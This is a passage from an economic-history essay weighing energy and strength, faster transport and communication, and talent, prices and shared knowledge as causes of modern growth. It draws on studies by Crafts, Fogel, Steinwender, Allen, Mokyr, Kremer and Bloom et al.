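People who regard energy as the main cause of modern growth can accept all of Crafts's figures. Growth accounting values a horsepower at what it earned, and an input can earn little even if the economy would collapse without it. Water, for example, is essential but makes up a small part of most household budgets. Crafts himself says that his method cannot show how much a new technology sped up growth, since nobody knows what people would have invested in instead. Smil also notes that the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States each became the leading economy after exploiting a better fuel early, which was peat for the Dutch, coal for Britain and oil for the United States.

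The same uncertainty about investment can also make steam look less important. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the extra capital invested in a new technology should not count toward its contribution, because that capital would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Counting only the improvements in the technology itself would roughly halve steam's peak contribution, to 0.21 points. Crafts concludes that steam's effect was never large enough to be the main explanation for nineteenth-century growth. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004), he nevertheless attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to technological change, of which steam was a small and late part.

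Smil emphasises energy but does not think it explains the course of history. Textile mills, the centre of the Industrial Revolution, commonly ran on water power, and in 1850 England still had more shoemakers than coal miners. The Soviet Union, Iran and Nigeria had abundant energy and mismanaged their economies, whereas Japan, South Korea and Taiwan prospered with almost none of their own. The last comparison is weakened by the fact that these three countries import fuel. By Smil's figures, Japan used over 170 gigajoules of energy per person in 2000, nearly three times the world average. A country can evidently grow rich on imported energy, but these cases do not show that it could do so without any energy.

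Wrigley mainly asks what would have stopped growth, while Crafts asks how much steam added to it in each period. Calculations of how much wood ironmaking would have needed strongly support the claim that growth on the nineteenth-century scale was impossible without coal or something like it. The evidence that energy started this growth is weaker, because English people had burned coal for generations before anyone built a steam engine, and historians still disagree about whether talent, prices or shared knowledge produced the engine.

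### What employers pay for strength

Steam made raw power very cheap. At Crafts's prices for a Lancashire mill, steam power equal to one person working at 100 watts cost about £2.70 a year in 1800 and about 54 pence in 1910, less than any labourer could have lived on. Employers kept hiring people because they also needed dexterity, eyesight and judgement, and in some jobs they still paid more for strength.

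Thomas and Strauss (1997), in *Health and Wages*, found signs of this in urban Brazil. Taller men and women earned more, as did men with a higher body mass index (weight relative to height), especially those with little education. Since less-educated men do more manual work, Thomas and Strauss suggest that employers may be rewarding strength. Height is a more ambiguous sign of strength. LaFave and Thomas (2013), in *Health and Cognition at Work*, point out that tall workers may be stronger, but are also likely to have had better food and health care in early childhood, which can improve other abilities that employers value.

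Pitt, Rosenzweig and Hassan (2010), in *Human Capital Investment and the Gender Division of Labor*, measured strength more directly in rural Bangladesh, where about two-thirds of men did manual work such as farming and rickshaw pulling. They recorded what people ate and did over 24 hours, and estimated the part of each person's body mass that these and other measured factors did not explain. They treated this part as the person's natural endowment, and used repeated measurements to correct for errors in it. Comparing men by weight alone would have been misleading, because a well-paid man can buy more food and hard work burns weight off.

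Men one standard deviation above the average in this endowment, and so larger than about five in six other men, had a 5.9 per cent stronger grip. Boys with a similar size advantage earned 7.1 per cent higher wages as adults, despite about half a year less schooling. Larger boys were more likely to be working instead of attending school, which makes sense if a strong boy gives up more pay by staying in class. The larger men did no worse on a test of non-verbal reasoning once Pitt and colleagues took their schooling into account, so they were not simply less able.

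Dividing the wage gain by the gain in grip strength suggests an elasticity a little above 1. This is only a rough guide to the value of strength, because the two estimates come from different groups of men, and larger men may also be healthier or tire less easily. Pitt and colleagues found that strength paid less, and schooling paid more, in less strenuous occupations.

Evidence from China fits this pattern. *The changing returns to physical exercise in China (2010–2023)* reports that the link between exercise and income was about 2.5 times as strong among rural residents as among urban residents. Rural work tends to be more physical. However, people with higher incomes may have more time to exercise, so the link does not prove that exercise raises income.

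As machines and office jobs replace heavy labour, strength should lose value compared with other abilities. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from women's employment. Pitt and colleagues cite Rendall's model of the American economy, in which technical change that reduced the need for strength helps explain changes in women's wages and employment. Heath and Jayachandran (2016), in *The Causes and Consequences of Increased Female Education and Labor Force Participation*, attribute part of the rise in women's employment in developing countries to a shift from "brawn-based" industries to services. However, women's education and many other things changed at the same time.

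### What superhuman strength would add today

Suppose someone became a hundred times as strong as an ordinary labourer and could work at 10 kilowatts all day. With electricity at 20 pence a kilowatt-hour, an electric motor could do the same work for little more than £2 an hour. Many people already control far more power than that. Smil calculates that an American household with a large house and three vehicles controlled close to half a megawatt in 2000, about as much as a Roman landowner could have obtained from 6,000 strong slaves.

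The strong person would be worth more than £2 an hour wherever a motor or crane cannot easily go. She could lift rubble off earthquake survivors, carry patients down a narrow staircase or repair a bridge on a mountain path. Such work can save lives, but it is a small part of a modern economy, and robots may eventually do some of it.

She would also need around 275,000 kilocalories of food to work for eight hours at 10 kilowatts, because human muscles turn at most about a quarter of the energy in food into work. That is enough to feed more than a hundred ordinary people for a day. If everyone had such a body and used it fully, the world would run out of farmland, just as Britain would have run out of woodland if it had made its iron without coal.

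A more modest gain for everyone would help most where people still dig and carry by hand. If farmers became twice as strong, they might till a hectare in 200 hours instead of 400. That would help a family that cannot afford animals or machinery a great deal, although a pair of oxen would save them more time. Hired labourers would probably gain less than the wages in Bangladesh suggest, because the larger men there were competing with weaker ones. If everyone became stronger, strength would be more plentiful and employers could pay less for it.

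## What happened when travel and messages became faster

Engines also made travel faster, and the telegraph let news travel faster than any person could. The table gives round figures for typical speeds.

| Means | Speed | Time to cover 1,000 km without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5 km/h | 200 hours |
| Mounted courier changing horses | 15 km/h | 67 hours |
| Express train around 1890 | 80 km/h | 12.5 hours |
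| Modern high-speed train | 300 km/h | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Airliner | 900 km/h | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Concorde | 2,150 km/h | 28 minutes |
| Signal in an optical fibre | 720 million km/h | 0.005 seconds |

An airliner flies about 180 times as fast as a person walks. A signal in an optical fibre travels nearly 50 million times as fast as a courier on horseback, a larger increase than the 15 million-fold rise in power that Smil calculated.

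### America without railways

In 1964 Fogel published an estimate of how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. He calculated their social saving, which is the extra cost of using the next best transport instead. That meant boats for long distances and horse-drawn wagons for the rest.

Fogel took the farm produce that Americans actually shipped and calculated what moving it by water and wagon would have cost. Over long distances, boats were cheaper than trains. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) lists Fogel's rates for moving a ton one mile as 0.49 cents by river, 0.63 cents by rail and 23.1 cents by wagon. Over 1,000 miles, a river boat would save $1.40 a ton compared with rail. But if a farm was ten miles further from the river than from a railway station, the longer wagon trip would add $2.31 a ton, making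 the railway 91 cents cheaper overall.

Fogel then added costs that freight rates left out. Boats lost more cargo, and merchants would have needed larger stocks because boats were slow and northern canals froze in winter. Some farms were so far from water that hauling their crops by wagon would have cost more than the crops were worth. Fogel assumed farmers would abandon this land, and he counted the lost rent instead of the cost of hauling.

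The total came to 2.7 per cent of national income, which an economy growing by 3 per cent a year makes up in less than a year. Fogel regarded this as an upper limit, because without railways people would have shipped less or farmed nearer to rivers. He also thought about 5,000 miles of new canals would have reduced the loss. Speed itself mattered little in his calculation, since it mainly affected how much stock merchants held.

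### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, based their estimate on the price of farmland. They could not simply compare places with and without railways, because by 1890 railways ran almost everywhere. A new line can also help towns far away from it, or harm a river port whose customers can now buy elsewhere. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore calculated each county's market access, which measures how many people it can trade with and how cheaply. A simple version of the formula is:

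market access = the sum of L/τᶿ over all other counties

Here L is the other county's population, τ is the price of goods on arrival divided by their price at the start, and θ determines how sharply trade falls as transport costs rise. If θ is 4, a city of a million people counts as about 200,000 when transport adds 50 per cent to the price of goods. If a new railway cuts that to 10 per cent, the same city counts as about 680,000.

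Donaldson and Hornbeck found the cheapest route between every pair of counties and measured how land values changed as market access grew between 1870 and 1890. They then removed all the railways from the 1890 map and recalculated market access. Without railways, farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value, a loss Hornbeck equates to 3.2 per cent of national income.

This is close to Fogel's figure, although the methods differ. Fogel priced individual shipments and assumed which farms would fail, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck based their estimate on how land values had responded to better transport. Land values capture the whole benefit only if workers and capital move freely and markets are efficient. In that case, workers and investors earn the same everywhere, so landowners near a new railway receive all the gain.

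In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) do not assume that markets are efficient. Manufacturers in census records spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this gap as evidence that factories produced too little, for example because firms charged high markups or could not borrow. If so, expansion would add more value than it cost. Suppose a county uses $80 of inputs to make $100 of goods, and better transport lets it increase both by a fifth. It then uses $96 of inputs to make $120 of goods, so its surplus rises from $20 to $24 even though no factory has become more efficient.

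| Estimate | What it counts | Loss without railways in 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra transport costs and rent from abandoned farms | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower farmland values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same national population | Lost surplus as production moves between counties | 5.5%, or 8.2% with Fogel's transport costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller national population | Lost surplus as production moves and shrinks | 27% |

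The 27 per cent figure assumes that without railways fewer people would have lived in the United States, and that those who did would have been as well off as before, so much of the loss comes from a smaller population rather than poorer workers. Both of Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimates depend on what caused the difference between sales and costs. If part of it covered expenses that the census missed, the benefit of expansion was smaller. Hornbeck and Rotemberg still give good reason to doubt that Fogel's figure is an upper limit, because it leaves out the value of activity that would have disappeared along with the railways. They also find that extra canals would have reduced the 27 per cent loss only to 24 per cent.

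None of these estimates isolates the effect of speed. Railways mattered largely because they carried heavy goods cheaply to places boats could not reach, and a superhumanly fast runner could not do that.

### The Atlantic cable and the price of cotton

The telegraph is a better test of speed because it sped up news but not goods. Before 1866, news crossed the Atlantic by steamship, which usually took about ten days. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a case in October 1865 when demand for cotton jumped in Liverpool, but prices in New York did not react until a steamship brought the news.

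On 28 July 1866 the first lasting transatlantic cable began carrying messages. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used this as a natural experiment. Four earlier attempts at a lasting connection had failed and weather affected the cable-laying, so merchants could not have known when the cable would start working. She collected daily cotton prices, shipments and freight costs from newspapers for the year before and the year after. The newspapers also reported when each piece of foreign news had left and arrived, so she could see what merchants knew each day.

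| Average | Year before the cable | Year after the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of news from Liverpool | 10.0 days | 1.3 days |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, per pound of cotton | 2.56 pence | 1.65 pence |
| Daily exports from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The average price gap fell by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 per cent. Steinwender allowed for changes in cotton supply and transport costs, because the cotton trade's recovery after the American Civil War ended in 1865 might have explained part of the change. The results barely changed. She also looked at smaller variations in how old news was when it arrived. Before the cable, the price gap was steadier when good weather brought steamships in early, and afterwards it was less steady when the cable broke down.

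The average gap fell less as a percentage of the New York cotton price, from 16 to 14 per cent, because cotton became about a quarter cheaper. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because merchants paid most transport costs by weight. The fall in variance is stronger evidence because it was about as large relative to prices as in pence.

Steadier prices were valuable because large mistakes cost disproportionately more than small ones. In Steinwender's model, the loss from sending the wrong amount of cotton is at least:

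(price gap after transport costs)² ÷ 2(slope of demand + slope of supply)

The gap in this formula is the difference between the New York price when the cotton leaves and the Liverpool price when it arrives. The slopes measure how much prices change with the quantity of cotton. With the slopes fixed, gaps of 2 pence on two successive days have squares that add up to 8. Gaps of 0 and 4 pence have the same average, but their squares add up to 16, so the loss is twice as large.

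Steinwender estimates that the telegraph's benefit equalled 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4 to 13 per cent. Three-quarters of it came from steadier price gaps. If other goods gained nothing, the benefit equalled about 3 per cent of all American exports, or only 0.3 per cent of national income for an economy that exported a tenth of its output. But the estimate covers one commodity and one year, and omits later benefits such as smaller stocks in Liverpool.

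### News that arrives before the goods

The telegraph let information cross the Atlantic ahead of goods for the first time. Faster ships would have brought some of the same benefits, but they would still have carried the news and the cotton together. With the telegraph, a merchant could learn the Liverpool price before deciding how much cotton to load, and could sell cotton that was still at sea. Traders began making transatlantic contracts for future delivery in about 1868, and organised exchanges for them developed in the 1870s.

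A telegraph office can also send the same price to ten ports in one morning, whereas a fast messenger can visit only one port at a time. Messages weigh almost nothing, so sending them faster does not require the extra fuel that a faster ship would burn. But messages cannot replace transport altogether. After July 1866 cotton still took just as long to cross the ocean, and the news was useful only because merchants had ships available and could change their orders.

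### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airliners have become slightly slower since the 1960s. In 2009, MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gave their usual cruising speed as 480 to 510 knots (about 890 to 945 km/h), compared with 525 knots (972 km/h) for the Boeing 707, a common 1960s airliner. Scheduled flights also take longer. In 2011, Slate found that flying from New York to Denver took 19 minutes longer than in 1983.

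Fuel is the main reason airliners do not fly faster. Air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10 per cent faster through the same air produces about 21 per cent more drag. Modern engines save fuel by using large fans to push a lot of air backwards fairly slowly, and they work best at somewhat lower speeds. Slower aircraft can also have wings that are less sharply swept, which can be smaller, lighter and cheaper.

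Aircraft that fly faster than sound face another problem, because their pressure waves merge into a shock wave that people all along the route hear as a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and many other countries imposed bans. Concorde, a joint British and French airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about twice the speed of sound, mainly across the Atlantic. It crossed from New York to London in just under three and a half hours, compared with about seven today, but it burned a lot of fuel and served only a small luxury market.

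Flying time is also only part of a journey. If a passenger spent four hours getting to and from airports and waiting in them, Concorde cut the whole trip by about a third, from 11 hours to 7.5.

The aircraft company Boom Supersonic blames government projects for building large supersonic airliners before they could be efficient, and the ban on overland supersonic flight for then destroying the business case for better ones. Boom hopes to sell a supersonic airliner, so it has an interest in this explanation. The ban probably discouraged investment by closing profitable overland routes. But supersonic flights over the Atlantic remained legal, and no airline has offered one since 2003, so cost must also be a large part of the explanation.

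### Supersonic flight in 2025 and 2026

Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025. According to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), it did so again a few weeks later without anyone on the ground hearing a boom. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground. At modest supersonic speeds and in suitable weather, this difference in speed bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground.

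In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing the overland ban with a noise limit. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that the limit would allow a sonic boom to raise air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, or about 5 pascals. The FAA also plans noise standards for take-off and landing, and RTTNews' *FAA Sets Noise-based Certification Standard For Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. NASA is testing an experimental aircraft, the X-59, whose shape should make the boom quieter. It first flew faster than sound in June 2026.

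Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at 1,770 km/h, slower than Concorde. It would have to fly even slower over land to avoid a sonic boom, but AviationPros' *Supersonic Flight Bill Clears First Committee Step in US House* (2026) reports that it could still save at least 90 minutes on a flight across the United States.

Rolls-Royce left the engine project in 2022 and three other large manufacturers declined to take part, so Boom decided to build its own engine. On 21 November 2026 the company ran a prototype of the engine's core for the first time. It plans to use the core first in turbines that power AI data centres, partly to pay for the airliner. Boom's target for carrying passengers was 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, said in October that it would take longer. In March he had put the chances of Overture ever entering service at 50-50,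 according to UA.News' *United CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*. United has a conditional agreement to buy the aircraft, so Kirby has no obvious reason to understate its prospects.

### What more speed would add

A person who could run at 100 km/h would still be slower than a car on a clear motorway. She would need about 6 kilowatts just to push through the air, sixty times the power a labourer can sustain. She would be most useful where vehicles cannot go, for example when reaching a heart-attack patient at the top of a tower block.

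Fast hands would be useful in more jobs. A bricklayer who worked ten times as fast could do the work of ten, if the mortar set quickly enough and other workers kept her supplied with bricks. But she would also have to see and correct her mistakes ten times as fast, so her mind would need to speed up too.

Messages can't get much faster, because light in a fibre already travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space. New York and London are about 5,600 km apart, so a signal takes at least 28 thousandths of a second by fibre. At the full speed of light it would take 19. Some financial traders pay for savings this small to act before their rivals, but most people would not notice the difference. An email can cross the Atlantic in a fraction of a second, but the recipient may take hours to reply.

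Faster travel would add more if everyone had it and could take goods along. Suppose people could go anywhere instantly at no cost. Someone who commutes for an hour a day would save that hour, but as with railways, this would be only part of the benefit. A nurse could live in one country and work in another, and a farmer could sell fresh fruit on any continent. Video calls already make some journeys unnecessary, but goods still have to be transported.

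## Whether talent, prices or shared knowledge produced the machines

The main argument for ranking intelligence above strength and speed is that every crane, railway and telegraph began as somebody's idea. If intelligence can supply strength and speed through machines, but neither can supply intelligence, then more intelligence should eventually bring more of all three.

Machines have also helped people learn. Steam-driven presses made books cheaper, and better farm tools freed children to go to school. But a press only spreads ideas that someone has already had, so this objection weakens the argument only a little.

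Timing is a bigger problem for the talent explanation. People in 1800 had much the same brains as people in 1600, so inborn intelligence cannot explain why steam engines spread in eighteenth-century Britain and not earlier or elsewhere. Something else must have changed, and historians disagree about whether it was mainly prices or knowledge. Intelligence could still have been essential, and a large rise in it might have brought the engines sooner.

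### Why early engines paid in Britain

The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that people invented and adopted the new machines where it was profitable to do so. He gives a short version of the argument in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution British?* on VoxEU. Success in foreign trade made London grow from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. The city ran short of wood, and by the end of the sixteenth century firewood and charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same heat. Mining expanded, and coalfields such as Newcastle's came to have the cheapest energy in the world. Trade also raised the demand for labour, and workers in London and Amsterdam could earn about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while most workers elsewhere in Europe and Asia earned only just enough.

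Pottery kilns show how such prices affect design, since English and Chinese kilns each made sense at local prices. English kilns were cheap to build but let most of the heat escape through a hole in the top. Chinese kilns saved fuel by drawing the hot air through one chamber after another, but they cost more to build and took more labour to run.

The same reasoning applies to steam. Allen reports that engines used 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and only 2 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth. Suppose a mine needs 10 horsepower for 4,000 hours a year, and the horses that now do the work cost £500. An early engine would burn about 800 tons of coal a year and a later one about 36. The table gives the yearly fuel bill at two invented coal prices.

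| Price of coal | Early engine | Later engine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 shillings a ton | £200 | £9 |
| 30 shillings a ton | £1,200 | £54 |

The early engine saves £300 a year where coal is cheap and loses £700 a year where it is expensive, not counting the cost of the engine itself. The later engine saves money in both places. Allen uses this to explain why the Industrial Revolution was at first confined to Britain and then spread. British engineers kept reducing their engines' fuel use even though coal was cheap in Britain, until the engines also saved money in countries where coal was expensive.

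The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun many threads at once, used no coal, so its profitability depended on its price relative to the wages it saved. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2009), Allen calculated that a jenny cost 70 shillings (840 pence) in England, where a spinner earned 6.25 pence a day. That is 134 days' wages. In France, a jenny cost 140 livres (2,800 sous) and a spinner earned 9 sous a day, so buying one took 311 days' wages. He estimated the yearly return at 38 per cent in England and 2.5 per cent in France.

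Adoption followed the same pattern. An English exile took a jenny to France in 1771 and the French government promoted it, but by the late 1780s France had only 900 jennies, while England had over 20,000. The government also backed an English-style ironworks in Burgundy with plenty of capital, suitable raw materials and experienced English engineers, but it failed commercially because coal cost too much. This is good evidence for Allen's explanation, since the French had the knowledge and lacked only the prices that made the technology profitable in England.

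High wages alone were not enough either. The economics blog Stochastic Trend (2009) notes that wages were also high in the Low Countries, but coal was more expensive relative to wood there than in London or, especially, on the British coalfields.

The evidence from ironworks and jennies shows who used the machines, but Allen extends the argument to who invented them. He thinks the ideas behind the machines were simple but the engineering was expensive, so investors would pay for years of development only where the finished machine would sell. This is plausible but harder to test, because nobody can count the French inventors who gave up on an unprofitable idea.

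### The dispute over wages

Allen's critics have mostly attacked the claim that English labour was expensive. Judy Stephenson (2018), in *'Real' Wages?*, examined the accounts of London building contractors. She concluded that historians had been treating the daily rates that contractors charged their customers as wages, and that the workers received 20 to 30 per cent less.

Jane Humphries (2013) objected that Allen had relied on men's wages, although women and children did most of the spinning. Allen (2015) replied in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* with new evidence that women and children had also earned high wages. He added that women's pay rose around 1750, making spinning machines much more profitable, which helped explain their timing. Humphries and Schneider (2019) then collected records of hand spinners' pay in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* and found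 that it was low and did not rise substantially before the machines arrived. Allen has disputed their reading of this evidence.

For the jenny, spinners' wages matter more than builders' wages because a machine saves the wages of the people it replaces. If an English spinner had earned only 4 pence a day, a jenny would have cost 210 days' wages instead of 134. Based on Allen's figures for France, it would still have been a better purchase in England than in France, but by a smaller margin.

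Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2014) raised a different objection in *Precocious Albion*, arguing that British workers produced more than French ones because they were better fed, healthier and more skilled. If a worker is paid 50 per cent more and makes 50 per cent more cloth, the wage cost per yard is the same, so a machine that replaces the worker saves no more per yard than it would elsewhere.

The part of Allen's theory about coal is better supported than the part about wages, but it explains fewer of the period's inventions, since many of them burned no coal.

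### The people who made inventions work

While Allen explains the demand for inventions, the economic historian Joel Mokyr explains their supply, which he traces to "useful knowledge" of nature and technique that people could apply to production. This knowledge grew during the eighteenth century and became easier to obtain through books, lectures and scientific societies.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, accept that high wages may have steered inventors towards saving labour, but doubt that wages can explain why people were inventing so much. Progress extended well beyond cotton and steam to smallpox vaccination, canned food and gas lighting, none of which mainly saved on wages.

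Meisenzahl and Mokyr divide the work of invention among three groups. A few major inventors made the breakthroughs, a larger number of "tweakers" improved and adapted them, and skilled "implementers" built the machines and kept them running. James Watt's steam engine needed all three. In 1765 he wrote that his main difficulty in building engines was "always smith-work", and he had trouble finding men who could fit the parts together. He succeeded partly because the ironmaster John Wilkinson could bore accurate cylinders and because talented employees such as William Murdoch improved the engines. Leonardo da Vinci had no such support, and Meisenzahl and Mokyr describe his many inventions as economically meaningless curiosities.

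Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied the people just below the famous inventors by collecting biographies of 758 men and one woman, born between 1660 and 1830, who had improved some technology in Britain. They compared the whole group with its 72 best-known members.

| | All 759 | 72 best known |
|---|---|---|
| Served an apprenticeship | 40% | 54% |
| Attended university | 15% | 24% |
| No training, or none recorded | 41% | 18% |
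| Never took out a patent | 40% | 19% |
| Published or belonged to a learned or technical society | 52% | 63% |

Among those whose training is known, two-thirds had been apprentices and about a quarter had attended university. Most therefore learned from a master in a workshop, where much of the skill was hard to put into words. Many also shared what they knew. Textiles were the exception. Only about a tenth of people in that industry published or joined a society, and 81 per cent took out at least one patent. Meisenzahl and Mokyr warn that Allen, who relies heavily on textiles, may be generalising from an unusual industry.

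The sample has weaknesses, some of which Meisenzahl and Mokyr point out. Only people who left a record could enter it, and publishing or joining a society creates a record, so 52 per cent may be too high for skilled workers in general. It also contains no French or Dutch mechanics, so it cannot show that Britain had more skill than its rivals. For that, they rely on other evidence. Foreign employers hired many British mechanics, although the law forbade the mechanics to emigrate until 1824, and several continental inventions, such as the continuous paper-making machine, were first used in Britain.

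This kind of skill differs from intelligence. A clever person can grasp how a steam engine works in an afternoon, but boring an accurate cylinder takes years of practice and good tools. A superhumanly intelligent Watt would still have needed Wilkinson to bore his cylinders, although he might have designed an engine that tolerated less accurate ones.

The theories also overlap. Allen thinks high wages gave British parents the money for schooling and apprenticeships, so prices may have produced some of the skill that Mokyr emphasises. Neither skill nor cheap coal was enough alone. The Burgundy ironworks had skilled engineers but failed with expensive coal, and Watt struggled with a shortage of skilled smiths even though his coal was cheap.

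### Inventions made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If different people often make the same invention at about the same time, no single inventor can have been essential.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist. In a passage Kelly (2010) quotes, they write that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways. Once both railways and electric motors existed, combining them was obvious.

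In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that the ones made only once need a special explanation, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains. He cited the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that others later made again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators attend to the problem.

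Examples of independent discovery don't show how common it is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else publishes first in about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database, the figure is 2.9 per cent. For patents, disputes at the US patent office suggest a rate of only about 0.02 per cent.

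The economist Matt Clancy uses these figures to estimate how likely it is that someone else would publish an idea a researcher abandoned. If that chance is *p* each year, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 3 per cent, this is 54 per cent, so an ordinary idea might easily be lost for a generation. Important problems attract more people, and with *p* at 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes falls to 12 per cent.

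In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took from a historical list about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and searched for independent rivals. For 105 of them (55 per cent), at least one other person had described a workable idea or seriously tried to build it. In 72 cases (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, and he counted some that failed. Even so, he found no rival for 85 inventions, so the legal scholar Mark Lemley seems to go too far in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* when he claims that almost all significant technologies have several inventors.

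Isolated groups of scientists also miss each other's discoveries. Clancy mentions the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and could find nobody in the United States to help. After the Cold War he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

The evidence therefore suggests that removing one great inventor would usually have delayed an important technology rather than prevented it. The loss would be greatest for ideas whose importance nobody saw in advance, because few people were looking for them.

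The effect of adding a superhuman inventor is less clear. Merton did not dismiss genius. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that 30 other scientists, between them, also made. On this view, a genius does the work of many able people, and a superhuman mind might do the work of many geniuses. It could also pursue the unpromising ideas that everyone else ignores.

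But an inventor can be too early. In 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied to patent a kind of transistor, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own. Potter thinks that almost certainly no one could have built a working version with the materials of the time. Greater intelligence would have helped Lilienfeld only if it had let him produce purer materials.

### More people and more ideas

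If many people can make the same discovery, the number of people looking may matter more than how brilliant each one is. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) tested a version of this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so that

growth rate of technology = *g* × population

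where *g* is a constant. Twice as many people then make technology improve twice as fast. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Population should therefore grow in proportion to its own size.

World population estimates fit this surprisingly well. In AD 1 there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by about 0.06 per cent a year. By 1900 there were nearly ten times as many people, and the growth rate was about ten times as high. The pattern ended in the 1960s, when growth slowed because richer families had fewer children.

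Kremer's other test used regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been ahead in technology when Europeans reconnected them. Around 1500, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania, smaller still, had simpler tools than Australia, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

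Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The early population figures are rough guesses. The theory also explains little about individual countries, since China had more than twenty times Britain's population in 1750 and did not industrialise first. Kremer's evidence does support a link between population size and progress over thousands of years, when people everywhere had roughly the same inborn intelligence.

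### Rising effort for steady progress

Kremer's equation predicts that progress speeds up as the number of researchers grows, but progress has not sped up in recent decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) divided the growth rate of a technology by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

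Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 per cent a year, stayed fairly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7 per cent a year. They found that researchers' contributions also declined in work on crop yields and medicine. For the whole American economy, they estimate that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, and that each researcher's contribution to growth halves about every 13 years.

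These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling a chip's transistor count from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 2,000 transistors, while doubling it from 2 billion to 4 billion adds 2 billion. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds over 50,000 times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues wanted to explain economic growth, and percentages are the right measure for that, but they don't show that researchers are achieving less in every sense. Some of the decline could also come from hiring less able people as the profession grew 18-fold.

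Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, 2025) dispute the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed American firms' patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable. They attribute the slowdown to parts of growth unrelated to patenting. This does not settle the question, because patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and firms may simply have become more willing to file them.

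If Bloom and colleagues are right, steady progress has required more and more researchers. An 18-fold increase over 43 years did not make chips improve any faster. If the same increase had come in a single year, progress would probably have sped up, then slowed as the remaining problems became harder. Smarter researchers might face the same difficulty, although they could also solve problems that no number of ordinary researchers can.

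### Dividing the credit

Splitting the credit by percentage would not mean much, because a machine that needs a good idea, a skilled builder and a buyer would not exist if any one of them were missing.

Prices explain much about where people first used the early engines and jennies, but less about who invented them. Inherited knowledge and trained skill explain most of what any one inventor could achieve, as cumulative culture does for the makers of kayaks and bows. The number of people working on a problem strongly influences how soon someone solves it. Differences in individual intelligence probably affected who made a discovery more than whether anyone made it.

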